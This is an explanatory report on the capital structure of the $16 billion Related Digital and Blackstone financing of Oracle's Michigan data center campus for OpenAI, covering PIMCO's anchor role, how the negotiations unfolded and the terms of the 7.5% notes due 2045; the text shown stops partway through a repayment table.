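# Capital structure of the $16 billion Saline Township Oracle data center financing

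## The campus, the parties and the $16 billion

In April 2026 the developer Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone secured about $16 billion to build a data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, outside Ann Arbor. Oracle, the software and cloud company, will rent the entire campus and run computers there for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Investors provided $14 billion by buying bonds that pay 7.5% a year and fall due in 2045, and the owners put in the rest.

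OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital had announced the campus the previous October. They called it a multi-billion dollar investment but gave no exact figure, Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Oracle plan 1 gigawatt Stargate data center in Michigan* (2025). The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large US data centers. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) counts it toward a 4.5-gigawatt partnership with Oracle.

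### The parties

Related Digital, a venture of the New York property group Related Companies, is the developer and a part owner. According to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*, it launched in March 2025 and, while the financing was being arranged, had yet to deliver its first project, a 64-megawatt expansion in Ontario. The Michigan campus is about fifteen times that size.

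The other owners are Blackstone-affiliated funds, which hold the project with Related Digital through a joint venture. Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that represented Related Digital, helped form the joint venture. Related Digital and the Blackstone funds are the sponsors, the usual term for those who own a project and stand to profit from it.

PIMCO, a bond manager that invests $2.3 trillion, mostly for clients, was the anchor investor. An anchor investor commits to a large share of an issue early and so influences its terms. PIMCO used that influence to get long-dated bonds, although the project's side had first wanted shorter debt, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). PIMCO's counsel, Greenberg Traurig (2026), confirms that PIMCO-managed funds were the biggest buyer. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that PIMCO bought about $10 billion of the bonds, and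 PIMCO declined to comment to Reuters. PIMCO has since sold about half of the position, according to later Bloomberg reporting relayed in Chinese by 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*.

Bank of America was the structuring agent, the bank that works out how to divide a financing into pieces and on what terms investors will take each one. Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo advised Related Digital. The securities arms of these three banks and of Credit Agricole were the "initial purchasers", according to their counsel, Paul Hastings (2026). Initial purchasers buy the bonds from the borrower and resell them to investors.

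The tenant is an Oracle subsidiary, Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, and Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases, according to KBRA (2026), the agency that rated the bonds. OpenAI is Oracle's customer. KBRA lists it as neither tenant nor guarantor, so Oracle would still owe the campus's owners rent if OpenAI stopped paying Oracle.

### Debt, equity and what a note pays

Equity is the owners' own money, and debt is money the project must repay, with interest, before the owners get anything. In a deal one-thousandth the size, a building might cost $16 million, with lenders supplying $14 million and owners $2 million. If the building sells for $15 million, the lenders take their $14 million first and the owners are left with $1 million, so a fall of about 6% in the building's value costs them half their stake. At $13 million, the owners lose everything and the lenders are short $1 million.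 At $18 million, the owners double their money and the lenders still get $14 million.

RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC (the issuer) borrowed the $14 billion, so neither Related Digital nor Blackstone borrowed it in its own name. The issuer is a special-purpose entity, a company that exists to hold one project so that its debts stay separate from its owners' debts. If the owners of a $16 million building held this way had another $50 million in the bank, the lenders could take the building but ordinarily could not touch the $50 million. The separation also protects the lenders. If an owner went bankrupt over another property, that owner's creditors could at most claim its stake in the project company, and the project's lenders would still be repaid before them. In Michigan the separation has at least one gap, because The Related Companies, L.P. gave a limited guaranty for the construction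 period.

Oracle is not the borrower, but its credit still matters a great deal. The facility's projected cash flows are Oracle's rent, guaranteed by Oracle Corporation, and KBRA lists a decline in the tenant's credit quality among the things that could lead it to downgrade the bonds. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world’s biggest bond fund* goes too far when it concludes that investors are lending against those cash flows rather than Oracle's creditworthiness.

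The bonds are formally called senior secured notes. "Senior" means first in line for payment. "Secured" means the noteholders have a claim on particular property, the collateral, which they can have sold if the issuer defaults. For example, if a company owes $14 million to secured noteholders and $6 million to unsecured creditors, and its only building, the collateral, sells for $15 million, the noteholders get their full $14 million and the unsecured creditors share the remaining $1 million.

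The coupon is the annual interest rate on a note's face value, so the 7.5% coupon on the full $14 billion comes to $1.05 billion a year. Bloomberg's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* gives the issue price as $98.75 for each $100 of face value. If every buyer had paid that price, the issuer would have received $13.825 billion before fees while owing $14 billion. 杨 relays a claim by Bloomberg's sources that PIMCO, the anchor investor, paid clearly below the official price. If so, the issuer received less.

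A buyer who pays less than face value earns more than the coupon, and the yield measures how much: it is the annual return at a given price if every payment arrives on time. Take a ten-year note with a 7.5% coupon that repays all its principal at the end. At $98.75 it yields about 7.7%. At $90 it yields about 9.1%, because the buyer collects the same $7.50 a year on a smaller outlay and gains $10 at maturity. (The Michigan notes repay principal in installments, so their own yield takes a longer calculation.)

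A spread is the difference between a bond's yield and that of a comparison bond, measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A spread doesn't mean much unless the comparison bond is named. If the ten-year note yields 7.7%, a US Treasury bond 4.5% and the tenant's ordinary corporate bond 6.7%, the note's spread is 320 basis points over the Treasury bond and 100 over the tenant's corporate bond.

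The securities were sold under Rule 144A of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which covers unregistered securities that only large institutional investors may buy. An issuer using the rule does not have to file a public prospectus, so much of what outsiders know about the deal comes from law firms' notices, a rating agency's summary and people talking to reporters.

### The path of the money

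During construction, institutions pay the initial purchasers for the notes, and the initial purchasers pay the issuer. The sponsors add their equity through the joint venture. The issuer then pays the equipment suppliers and the general contractor, Walbridge.

Once the lease payments begin, Oracle's subsidiary pays rent to the issuer, which pays interest and principal to the noteholders. The issuer can pass whatever remains to the joint venture, and through it to Related Digital and the Blackstone funds. The leases are triple-net, meaning that the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent, so little of the rent should go toward running the buildings.

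In KBRA's rating case, the set of assumptions behind the rating, the debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) averages 1.14. The DSCR is the cash available to pay debt in a period divided by the interest and principal due in that period. On average, the issuer would have $1.14 for each $1.00 due to noteholders, leaving 14 cents that could go to the owners.

KBRA expects the buildings to reach substantial completion one after another between December 2026 and January 2028, but interest on the notes runs at $1.05 billion a year from the start. Until rent begins, the issuer has no tenant income to pay that interest. Presumably the $16 billion covers it, as is normal in project finance, in which case a good part of the money will not be spent on construction.

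### What the $16 billion buys

Paul Hastings describes the purpose of the notes as the "development, construction and ownership" of the project, which is consistent with a budget for land, buildings and the heavy equipment a data center needs. KBRA says the project had already procured its "owner-furnished, contractor-installed" equipment, meaning equipment the owner orders and the contractor installs. In data centers, this typically includes generators, switchgear and cooling units. The sponsors' announcement doesn't break down the budget, so the share for each category is unknown.

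The $16 billion almost certainly excludes the computer chips. Josh Pitcock, an Oracle senior vice president, said in December 2025 that Oracle, as tenant, would operate the data center after delivery, "outfitting it with the latest technology for our customer, OpenAI" (Pitcock (2025), in *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*). A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) describes a similar arrangement across Oracle's Stargate sites, with Oracle leasing the shells and concentrating its own spending on chips.

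OpenAI's figures also suggest that the $16 billion excludes computers. OpenAI put Stargate, including the Michigan campus, at over 8 gigawatts and more than $450 billion of investment, or roughly $56 billion per gigawatt. The Michigan campus costs about $16 billion for roughly one gigawatt. OpenAI's totals are approximate, and the $450 billion covers only three years, but the gap is hard to explain unless the larger figure includes computers and the smaller one does not. If Oracle owns the chips, the noteholders' collateral covers the buildings but not the computers inside them.

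The $16 billion also excludes some of the power supply. Related Digital (2026) and Blackstone said in their joint April 24 release that Oracle alone was financing the new battery storage. Pitcock wrote that Oracle would also pay for new transmission lines and an onsite substation.

### Checking the figures

The table sets out the headline numbers. Its sources include GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026), which on April 9 relayed a press report about a term sheet, the summary of proposed terms sent to possible investors. Another source, ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*, is a construction trade magazine's account of the site.

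| Item | Figure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | $16 billion | Related Digital | Parties' statement |
| Total financing | $16.3 billion, about 15% equity | GMT8 Press | Secondhand report of a term sheet, before pricing |
| Notes | $14 billion, 7.5%, due 2045 | Paul Hastings | Law firm's notice; KBRA gives the same amount |
| Price at issue | 98.75 cents on the dollar | Bloomberg | Unnamed people and Bloomberg data |
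| PIMCO's purchase | About $10 billion | Bloomberg | Unnamed people |
| Blackstone funds' equity | About $2 billion | Bloomberg | Press report; no amount in the parties' release |
| Related Digital's equity | Undisclosed | Related Digital | Parties' statement that it exists |
| Capacity | "More than a gigawatt" | Related Digital | Parties' statement |
| Capacity | 974 megawatts | KBRA | Rating agency's publication |
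| Pricing | April 24, 2026 | Bloomberg | Unnamed people |
| Closing | April 30, 2026 | Gibson Dunn | Law firm's notice |

The two dates are consistent because the buyers and seller fix the terms at pricing and exchange the money and notes at closing. The April 24 release announced that the financing "has been secured" but that closing was still subject to customary conditions. KBRA followed the same schedule, issuing a preliminary rating on the day of pricing (KBRA, 2026) and its final rating on May 1.

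The parties refer to three data center buildings and KBRA to four because the parties leave out the small core building. ENR describes three single-story halls of 550,000 square feet each and a core building of about 80,000 square feet, which matches KBRA's list of Compute 1, Compute 2, Compute 3 and "the Core".

Sources give different figures for the site's capacity. KBRA puts it at 974 megawatts, just under a gigawatt, while ENR, citing filings by opponents of the power contracts, expects the site to draw about 1,383 megawatts. The industry sometimes counts only the power that reaches the computers and sometimes everything the site uses, including cooling. KBRA may be using the narrower count and ENR the wider one, but neither defines its figure, and ENR also gives 1,383 megawatts as its figure for the battery storage. KBRA's number is the better one to use here because the financing's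 terms depend on the leases.

The $16.3 billion total rounds to $16 billion, a figure the sponsors apply to the campus rather than to the sum raised. The rounded total leaves no room for Related Digital's investment, because $14 billion of notes and $2 billion from Blackstone already add up to $16 billion. Yet the release states that Related Digital also invested. Simpson Thacher's *Related Digital and Blackstone Finance $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026), a notice from Blackstone's counsel, confirms that both owners contributed equity but gives no amounts. The Next Web attributes the $2 billion to the two owners together, while Bloomberg attributes it to the Blackstone funds alone, as does Bisnow's account of Bloomberg's reporting.

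Based on the term sheet, a rough estimate of Related Digital's equity is $300 million to $450 million. Subtracting $14 billion of notes from $16.3 billion leaves $2.3 billion of equity, while 15% of $16.3 billion is a little over $2.4 billion. The estimate is what remains after Blackstone's contribution of about $2 billion. Rounding could change it substantially, since the lower figure would fall to $100 million if Blackstone's contribution were $2.2 billion. The terms may also have changed in the two weeks before pricing.

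## How a construction loan became a bond on PIMCO's terms

OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced the campus in October 2025, before its financing was complete. Over the next six months Blue Owl Capital, the investment firm that had backed Oracle's largest data centers, stayed out of the deal. Blackstone cut the equity it planned to put in, and the debt changed from a construction loan into a bond that runs to 2045.

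| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | Local officials refuse to rezone the site, then settle a lawsuit; Blackstone pauses its talks in the meantime | Press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announce the campus | Parties' statement |
| Late 2025 | PIMCO offers to anchor the debt if it takes the form of long-dated bonds | Unnamed people |
| December 17, 2025 | News breaks that Blue Owl will not invest; Oracle says Related Digital chose another partner | Unnamed people; Oracle's statement |
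| January 26, 2026 | TD Cowen writes that Oracle-linked projects face much wider spreads | Analysts' note |
| January 28, 2026 | Bank of America is seeking $14 billion of debt, and Blackstone considers supplying some of it | Unnamed people |
| April 7, 2026 | PIMCO is in talks to help provide the $14 billion | Unnamed people |
| April 24, 2026 | The notes price, and the sponsors announce the financing | Unnamed people; parties' statement |

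### The first plan and the rezoning dispute

At Oracle's earlier sites, Blue Owl typically set up a special-purpose entity to own the data center and raised the debt from third parties, while Oracle committed at the outset to a long lease, according to the Financial Times' *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025). At Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl invested about $3 billion of equity and borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan. Oracle's rent over a 15-year lease will repay the loan. A person close to that deal told the newspaper that Blue Owl was aiming for returns of up to 25%.

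In Michigan, Blue Owl would probably have arranged up to $10 billion of financing and also made a large equity investment. The debt led by Bank of America began as a construction loan, according to Bisnow. Banks pay out a construction loan in stages as work proceeds, and the borrower pays interest only on what it has drawn, usually at a floating rate. The balance is due after a few years, when the building is finished and the tenant is paying rent, so the owner can normally replace the loan with cheaper, longer-term debt.

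The first delay came when local authorities refused to rezone the site, which was farmland, for a data center. A lawsuit followed, and its settlement allowed construction to begin in the first quarter of 2026. Blackstone paused its financing talks until the developer and the township reached agreement. This was an obvious precaution for an equity investor, because equity takes the first loss and farmland without permission to build a data center is worth a small fraction of a site with it.

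### Blue Owl's absence

On December 17, 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Blue Owl would not back the project because negotiations had stalled. People close to the deal said lenders had pushed for stricter lease and debt terms as the market grew uneasy about AI spending and Oracle's rising debt. Some said this made the project less financially attractive to Blue Owl than its earlier ones. Blue Owl also worried that the site might face delays.

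A Reuters source, cited in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025), put more weight on the leases, saying a key issue was that Blue Owl considered the existing Michigan leases less favorable than those it had helped structure for other Oracle sites. Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025) cites one person familiar with the matter for the delays, the lease terms and the debt terms.

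An equity investor in this position keeps the rent left after the lenders take their share, so it loses from both a less favorable lease and stricter debt terms. The lease can reduce the rent or make it less certain, and the debt terms increase the lenders' share. The effect on returns is large because the equity is small relative to the debt. At Abilene, one extra percentage point of interest on $10 billion of debt would cost the owners $100 million a year, more than 3% of their $3 billion investment.

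The lenders had reason to ask for more because Oracle's debt and lease commitments were growing quickly. Its net debt, including lease obligations, had risen from nearly $78 billion to about $105 billion in a year, and Morgan Stanley forecast that it would reach about $290 billion by 2028. Oracle's total lease commitments had risen from $100 billion to $248 billion in three months. One person familiar with Oracle's deals told the Financial Times that the company was getting more onerous lease terms than Amazon or Microsoft.

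Oracle gave a different account in a statement that Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) quotes. Oracle said that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options", that this partner was not Blue Owl, and that final negotiations over the equity were on schedule. Carmody's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"*, a report for the radio network Michigan Public, quotes Related Digital calling reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false". Related Digital declined to name the partner it had chosen.

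These accounts are more compatible than they sound. Both sides agreed that Blue Owl was out of the deal and that no replacement had signed. Blue Owl could have disliked the leases and so offered less for the project, and Related Digital could then have preferred a rival's offer. One rival, Blackstone, had been in talks before the township settlement, which supports Oracle's claim of competition.

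The people who spoke to the Financial Times, Reuters and Axios agree about the leases and debt terms, although some may be the same people. Later reporting that lenders demanded changes to Oracle's lease makes their explanation more believable, but no public source establishes who ended the talks.

Oracle's claim to be "on schedule" is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) reported that afternoon that, apart from Blue Owl, the financing was largely moving along as expected. Yet the sponsors took four more months to announce a financing. Investors reacted badly that day, and Oracle's shares, already far below their September peak, closed 5.4% lower.

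### Why another construction loan was hard to place

Banks rarely intend to keep all of a very large loan. A few banks commit the money and then sell pieces to other banks, insurers and funds, a process called syndication. In November 2025, for example, about 20 banks were providing roughly $18 billion for an Oracle-tied campus in New Mexico and preparing to sell the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were already leading a $38 billion debt package for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, according to Bloomberg's September report, *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025).

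A bank's share of a loan counts against its internal limits on lending to one company or industry until the bank sells that share. By early February 2026 banks were running into those limits, according to Wallstreetcn's *Scared of being borrowed! Banks are eager to find a "buyer"* (2026). They were still marketing both packages, which totaled $56 billion. One banker said Oracle's financiers had approached essentially every bank that does project finance. A $14 billion Michigan loan would have increased that total by a quarter and depended on the same tenant and the same customer, OpenAI.

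Banks had already tried to widen the pool of buyers by getting investment-grade ratings for the $56 billion of loans while the buildings were still under construction. The ratings let them approach insurers and other investors that usually avoid unfinished projects. Christine Brozynski, a partner at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, said such ratings had once been extremely rare for data centers but were becoming common. The Michigan notes later got a rating during construction too.

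A new loan could also make the older ones harder to sell. If the Michigan loan paid 1.5 percentage points more than the Texas loans, an investor would have little reason to buy a Texas loan at full price. Over four years, the difference in interest is worth about 5 cents on the dollar, so a bank with $1 billion of the older debt might have to sell it for $950 million. Investors were holding back for this reason. A senior US project finance banker described buyers wondering whether something with a higher yield would arrive two weeks later.

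Accounts differ on how serious the backlog was. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, citing the Financial Times, says JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to distribute the $38 billion and that some banks tried to sell at a discount to buyers outside banking. A person quoted in Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt* said the syndication was successful overall and slowed only at the tail end of a huge offering, but acknowledged that banks and institutions had grown wary of too much exposure to Oracle.

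AllMind AI's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan* reports that lenders eventually had less than $1 billion left to place. So the banks could sell Oracle-linked debt, but slowly, and they were still selling it while Bank of America sought financing for the Michigan project.

In a January 26 note, the investment bank TD Cowen estimated how much this was raising borrowing costs. Loans then on the market paid 2.5 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. For newer Oracle-linked projects that banks had not yet offered to investors, the spread had widened to between 3 and 4.5 points. On a $14 billion loan, the increase would add between $70 million and $280 million a year in interest.

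The 450 basis points are a spread over SOFR. Ordinary projects also pay a spread over SOFR, so Bisnow makes the increase look more than twice as large as it was when it describes the figure as a premium over the standard rates for such projects. CIO's *Oracle may slash up to 30,000 jobs* says borrowing costs had roughly doubled since September, which fits the top of TD Cowen's range only if "borrowing costs" means the spread and not the whole interest rate.

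TD Cowen based the note on its "checks", presumably conversations with people in the market, rather than on a list of completed loans, so the upper figure is best read as what some lenders were asking. Even so, TD Cowen said the new spreads were typical for borrowers below investment grade, although Oracle still had an investment-grade rating.

Oracle was also borrowing heavily in its own name. On February 1 it announced plans to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity in 2026, and it sold $25 billion of bonds within days, according to Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*. Investors who wanted exposure to Oracle could buy its ordinary bonds, which carried no construction risk, so the Michigan debt had to pay more to attract buyers.

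### Blackstone's changing contribution

At first, Blackstone looked likely to put in more money. Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported on January 28 that the firm, already in talks to provide equity, was also considering a debt investment, while other investors balked at the risks. Bank of America initially aimed for $14 billion in debt. In December the press had described a $10 billion deal, and the reports do not explain why the two sums differ.

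By April, Blackstone's planned equity had fallen to about $2 billion, half of what it had initially considered, according to Bisnow's account of Bloomberg's reporting. Techzine's *Oracle close to finalizing financing for Michigan data center* also describes a contribution well below earlier plans, though it probably draws on the same reporting.

Neither account explains why Blackstone put in $2 billion rather than the $4 billion it had considered. If the total had been $16 billion throughout, $4 billion from Blackstone would have left at most $12 billion to borrow. The property could then have lost a quarter of its value before the lenders lost anything. With $2 billion from Blackstone and $14 billion of debt, that cushion is about an eighth, plus whatever Related Digital put in. But Bank of America was already looking for $14 billion in January, so Blackstone may have considered the larger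 sum for a bigger budget or at an earlier stage.

Blackstone seems not to have invested in the debt. The sponsors' April announcement lists it only as an equity provider. By then PIMCO had agreed to buy most of the debt, and Bank of America had less need for another lender.

### Short, cheap debt or long, expensive debt

In late 2025, PIMCO's chief investment officer, Dan Ivascyn, was willing to have the firm anchor the financing if it was structured as higher-yielding, long-term bonds that matched the length of Oracle's lease. Bloomberg, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, attributed this account to people familiar with the discussions. Bank of America first pursued shorter, cheaper debt, in which other investors had shown initial interest.

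The owners had good reasons to prefer a short-term construction loan. Lenders usually charge less when they expect their money back sooner. The issuer would also have drawn the loan gradually during construction and paid interest only on what it had drawn, whereas the notes bear interest on the full amount from the start. Once Oracle was paying rent on finished buildings, the owners could hope to refinance at a lower rate.

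That last step exposes lenders to refinancing risk. Suppose the issuer had borrowed $14 billion for five years. In 2031 it would still owe nearly all of it, far more than a year's rent could cover, and would have to find new lenders. If Oracle's credit had deteriorated by then, new lenders might demand more interest than the rent could support, or refuse to lend. The original lenders would then be left with a claim on buildings leased to a less creditworthy tenant. Debt that matches the lease avoids most of this risk because the rent can repay the principal over time.

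PIMCO wanted long debt partly for safety and partly for income. If an investor expects rates or spreads to fall, a bond that pays 7.5% for many years is worth more to it than one that pays 7.5% for three. Bank of America and Related Digital wanted a call option, which would let the owners repay early and take away much of that advantage.

If yields on similar notes fell to 6%, a ten-year note with a 7.5% coupon would be worth about $111 for each $100 of face value. A borrower that could repay at $100 would have no reason to leave the note outstanding, and the investor would lose the other $11. Replacing $14 billion of 7.5% debt with 6% debt would save the borrower $210 million a year. Investors can ask for call protection, which compensates them when a borrower repays early. The stronger the protection, the less the borrower gains by repaying early.

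The two sides agreed on long-dated notes with a call option designed to protect PIMCO's returns. The owners could still repay early, but they would give up at least some of the profit from doing so.

The owners may not have paid much more for the longer debt. If SOFR were 3.7%, TD Cowen's range for new Oracle-linked loans would have meant interest of 6.7% to 8.2%. The notes' 7.5% rate falls within that range and is fixed until 2045. Short-term debt was cheaper when the talks began, but by late January that may have been true only for projects with tenants other than Oracle. The owners also avoided refinancing risk, since they could have lost the campus if a refinancing had failed.

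Bank of America's position had also weakened because Related Digital had promised full construction in the first quarter of 2026 and delivery on schedule, so contractors and equipment suppliers would soon need large payments whether or not the debt was in place. The bank returned to PIMCO months after their first conversations, willing to do a private deal on PIMCO's terms. On April 7, Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026) reported that the two were discussing roughly $14 billion of debt, possibly as a bond. The notes priced 17 days later.

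### What PIMCO obtained

PIMCO got the long maturity, the protection against early repayment and a 7.5% coupon. According to unnamed people whom 杨 cites through Bloomberg, it also got a discount on the official price, as it had when it was the anchor investor in an earlier financing for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana.

The size of the discount is not public. On about $10 billion of notes, each additional cent off the dollar would save PIMCO $100 million and raise the yield on a ten-year note by about 15 basis points. The discount matters most if the notes fall in price, because PIMCO would start losing money at a lower price than investors who paid the official $98.75.

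The Meta deal helps explain why PIMCO wanted this role again. PIMCO initially held roughly $18 billion of Meta's $27 billion debt package, according to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*. The debt priced at face value and traded above 110 cents on the dollar within about a week, giving PIMCO a paper profit of about $2 billion, and PIMCO had already sold more than $1 billion of the bonds. After that experience, it would naturally prefer a bond it could resell to a loan it might have to hold.

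PIMCO was also cautious. Ivascyn had warned about the sums going into AI infrastructure, and he personally approved each of the firm's deals in the sector, which a team of 30 to 40 people oversaw. PIMCO's president, Christian Stracke, said the firm took a leading role only "where we can structure the deals and drive the terms". Andrew Keches of Barclays similarly said that anchor investors in general may accept having a lot of money in one place if they can shape their own protection.

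The Financial Times reported that some investors other than PIMCO were also pushing for a higher yield. Newsquawk's *Investors reportedly pushing for a higher yield* (2026) dates the report to April 24, the day the notes priced. A summary by AI Directory says they wanted a yield more than 1 percentage point above that of Oracle's own bonds due in 2040, and the removal of the clause letting the issuer repay early. They were uneasy that Oracle was only a tenant and worried about what would happen if construction ran late or Oracle left the lease.

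These investors had much less leverage than PIMCO. With an anchor taking about $10 billion, the banks had around $4 billion left to sell, and anyone who found the terms too weak could decline. The call option survived in some form, so PIMCO's compromise prevailed on that point. The extra percentage point these investors requested was not extreme by later standards. On November 10, investment-grade bonds backed by data centers with large cloud companies as tenants traded about 146 basis points above those tenants' own bonds, according to PIMCO data relayed by 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026).

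The account of PIMCO dictating terms comes mostly from unnamed people and flatters PIMCO. PIMCO, Bank of America and Oracle declined to comment on it. The final terms support the account's central claim, since the notes have the long maturity that PIMCO wanted and the other side had resisted. It is less certain how hard the owners fought over the other terms.

### Anchoring, syndication and Apollo's method

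In an ordinary bond sale, banks propose terms, collect orders from many investors and adjust the price until they have enough. If demand is weak, they find out late. An anchor investor negotiates with the bank and the borrower before the wider sale, and the banks then offer the rest on the terms the anchor has accepted. In the Michigan deal, PIMCO was the anchor and took about 71% of the notes, so the sale depended almost entirely on its agreement.

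PIMCO, as the anchor, also depends on the banks. It has no broker-dealer license, which a US firm needs to sell securities to other investors as a business, so it relies on banks to syndicate the bonds it does not keep. It also needs them if it later wants to reduce its position, as it did in the months after the sale. One advantage of this arrangement is that banks can offer the bonds to a wide range of institutions. PIMCO worked with Morgan Stanley in this way in the Meta deal, while some competing asset managers would have restricted the pool of buyers.

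Apollo Global Management, an investment firm that competes for the same deals, does more of the selling itself. It typically underwrites a financing, or commits to provide the money, then syndicates roughly half by selling it to outside investors and collects fees on that half. If Apollo underwrote $14 billion and planned to keep $7 billion, but outside investors bought only $3 billion, it would be left with $11 billion. Apollo says it does not rely on syndication to offload debt, which would mean it underwrites only what it is willing to hold.

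PIMCO avoids that risk if it commits only to the share it wants and leaves the rest to the banks. The April reports make it less clear that PIMCO did this throughout. Bloomberg's sources said on April 7 that PIMCO could syndicate part of the debt, and AllMind AI's *Pimco Seeks to Sell Parts of $14 Billion Oracle Data Center Debt* describes PIMCO as seeking buyers for part of the $14 billion it was providing. If PIMCO had at some point committed to the full amount, it bore the risk of weak demand, much as Apollo would have. If it had only discussed the full amount, the issuer and the banks still bore the risk on the last $4 billion. The distinction no longer mattered by the time of pricing, because other investors bought the remainder.

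### Did US banks refuse the deal?

US banks worked on the Michigan deal, although CIO described them as pulling back from Oracle's expansion and The Next Web wrote in its headline that Oracle "needed" the world's biggest bond fund. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo were three of the four initial purchasers that Paul Hastings advised, and Credit Agricole of France was the fourth.

But buying notes for resale is a much smaller commitment than making a construction loan. Initial purchasers normally line up investors before they agree to buy, and they pass the notes on almost at once. They earn a fee and briefly bear the risk that a sale falls through. A construction lender bears the borrower's risk for years unless it can find someone to take over the loan, which banks were struggling to do in early 2026.

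The claim is therefore right only in the narrower sense that banks arranged and sold the debt and bond investors ended up holding it. It is unknown whether any bank turned down a Michigan construction loan. Bloomberg reported tricky timing and lenders with unsold loans, but no refusal. TD Cowen wrote of cases where US banks were "still open to lending", which implies that in other cases they were not, but it was describing Oracle-linked projects in general.

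Goldman Sachs's position shows how a bank could be reluctant to lend and still take part in the financing. Goldman was one of four banks administering the $18 billion New Mexico loan, which lenders were still marketing in February. A large Michigan loan would have given it more Oracle debt to hold or sell, whereas it earned a fee on the notes, and PIMCO had already agreed to buy most of them.

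## The notes: price, interest and repayment

The notes have no public prospectus, so outsiders have to assemble the terms from several sources. In the sponsors' April 24 release, Related Digital called the borrowing "fixed-rate, long term debt financing" and gave no coupon, price or repayment terms. Paul Hastings, counsel to the banks that resold the notes, gives the amount, coupon, ranking and year of maturity. Capital Group, an investment manager, gives the exact maturity date, March 30, 2045, in a list of one of its funds' holdings.

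| Term | Detail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | $14 billion | Paul Hastings |
| Coupon | 7.5%, fixed | Paul Hastings |
| Maturity | March 30, 2045 | Capital Group |
| Issue price | $98.75 per $100 of face value | Bloomberg, from unnamed people and its own data |
| Ranking | Senior secured | Paul Hastings |
| Form of sale | Rule 144A | Bloomberg, from unnamed people |
| Repayment | Six years of interest only, then 13 years of amortization | The Next Web, which names no source |
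| Early repayment | Call option on undisclosed terms | Advisor Perspectives, from unnamed people |

PIMCO's counsel, Greenberg Traurig, describes the same debt as a "private-debt package", a phrase that often refers to loans that a few lenders negotiate and hold. The parties negotiated this debt privately, but institutions can trade the resulting bond. Capital Group's fund holds it alongside US Treasury bonds and the debt of AbbVie and JPMorgan.

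### What the noteholders have a claim on

Public documents describe the collateral only loosely. The Next Web says the campus backs the notes. KBRA's May 1 rating announcement refers to a "collateral pool" that could change through asset sales, damage, a government taking of the property or "building releases". A release frees a building from the lenders' claim, normally in return for a repayment. The collateral therefore seems to include the buildings, and the contract may let the issuer remove one on certain conditions.

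That contract, the indenture, is not public. Lenders to a project like this usually take a mortgage, an assignment of the leases and rents, a pledge of the owners' stake in the borrowing company, and control over its bank accounts. The assignment of the leases probably matters most here because Related Digital is building the halls for one tenant. An empty hall might sell for much less than it cost, but a lender with rights over the lease can collect Oracle's rent.

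White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* (2026) describes the "lockbox" used in data center bonds rated below investment grade. The tenant pays rent into this account, which is controlled by a trustee who sets aside what the lenders are due before the developer gets any money. Issuers of those bonds must often also spend half of their surplus cash on offers to buy bonds back before paying dividends. The Michigan notes may well have a lockbox, but buyback offers are less necessary because the issuer already repays principal on a schedule.

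### The repayment schedule

The six-year and 13-year periods in the table add up to 19 years, but The Next Web also gives the maturity as 19.5 years. The period from the closing on April 30, 2026 to March 30, 2045 is 18 years and 11 months, which fits 19. The longer figure may come from an earlier proposal, since the same article puts the whole financing at $16.3 billion, the total in the term sheet that circulated before pricing.

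KBRA supports this general repayment pattern but does not give the years. It bases its rating partly on the "absence of reliance on lease renewal for note amortization", which means that principal is repaid in installments and that rent under the original leases should be enough to cover them. That seems inconsistent with a large balance remaining at maturity.

For an illustration, assume one payment a year, equal payments in the 13 amortization years and nothing left to repay at the end. In each of the first six years the issuer pays 7.5% of $14 billion, or $1.05 billion. The later payments follow from the standard formula for a level-payment loan, in which P is the principal, r the interest rate and n the number of payments:

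annual payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With P at $14 billion, r at 0.075 and n at 13, the payment is about $1.72 billion. The table shows selected years, in billions of dollars. Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.

| Year | Interest | Principal | Total paid | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 14.00 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.72 | 13.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.72 | 10.99 |
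| 14 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.72 | 6.97 |
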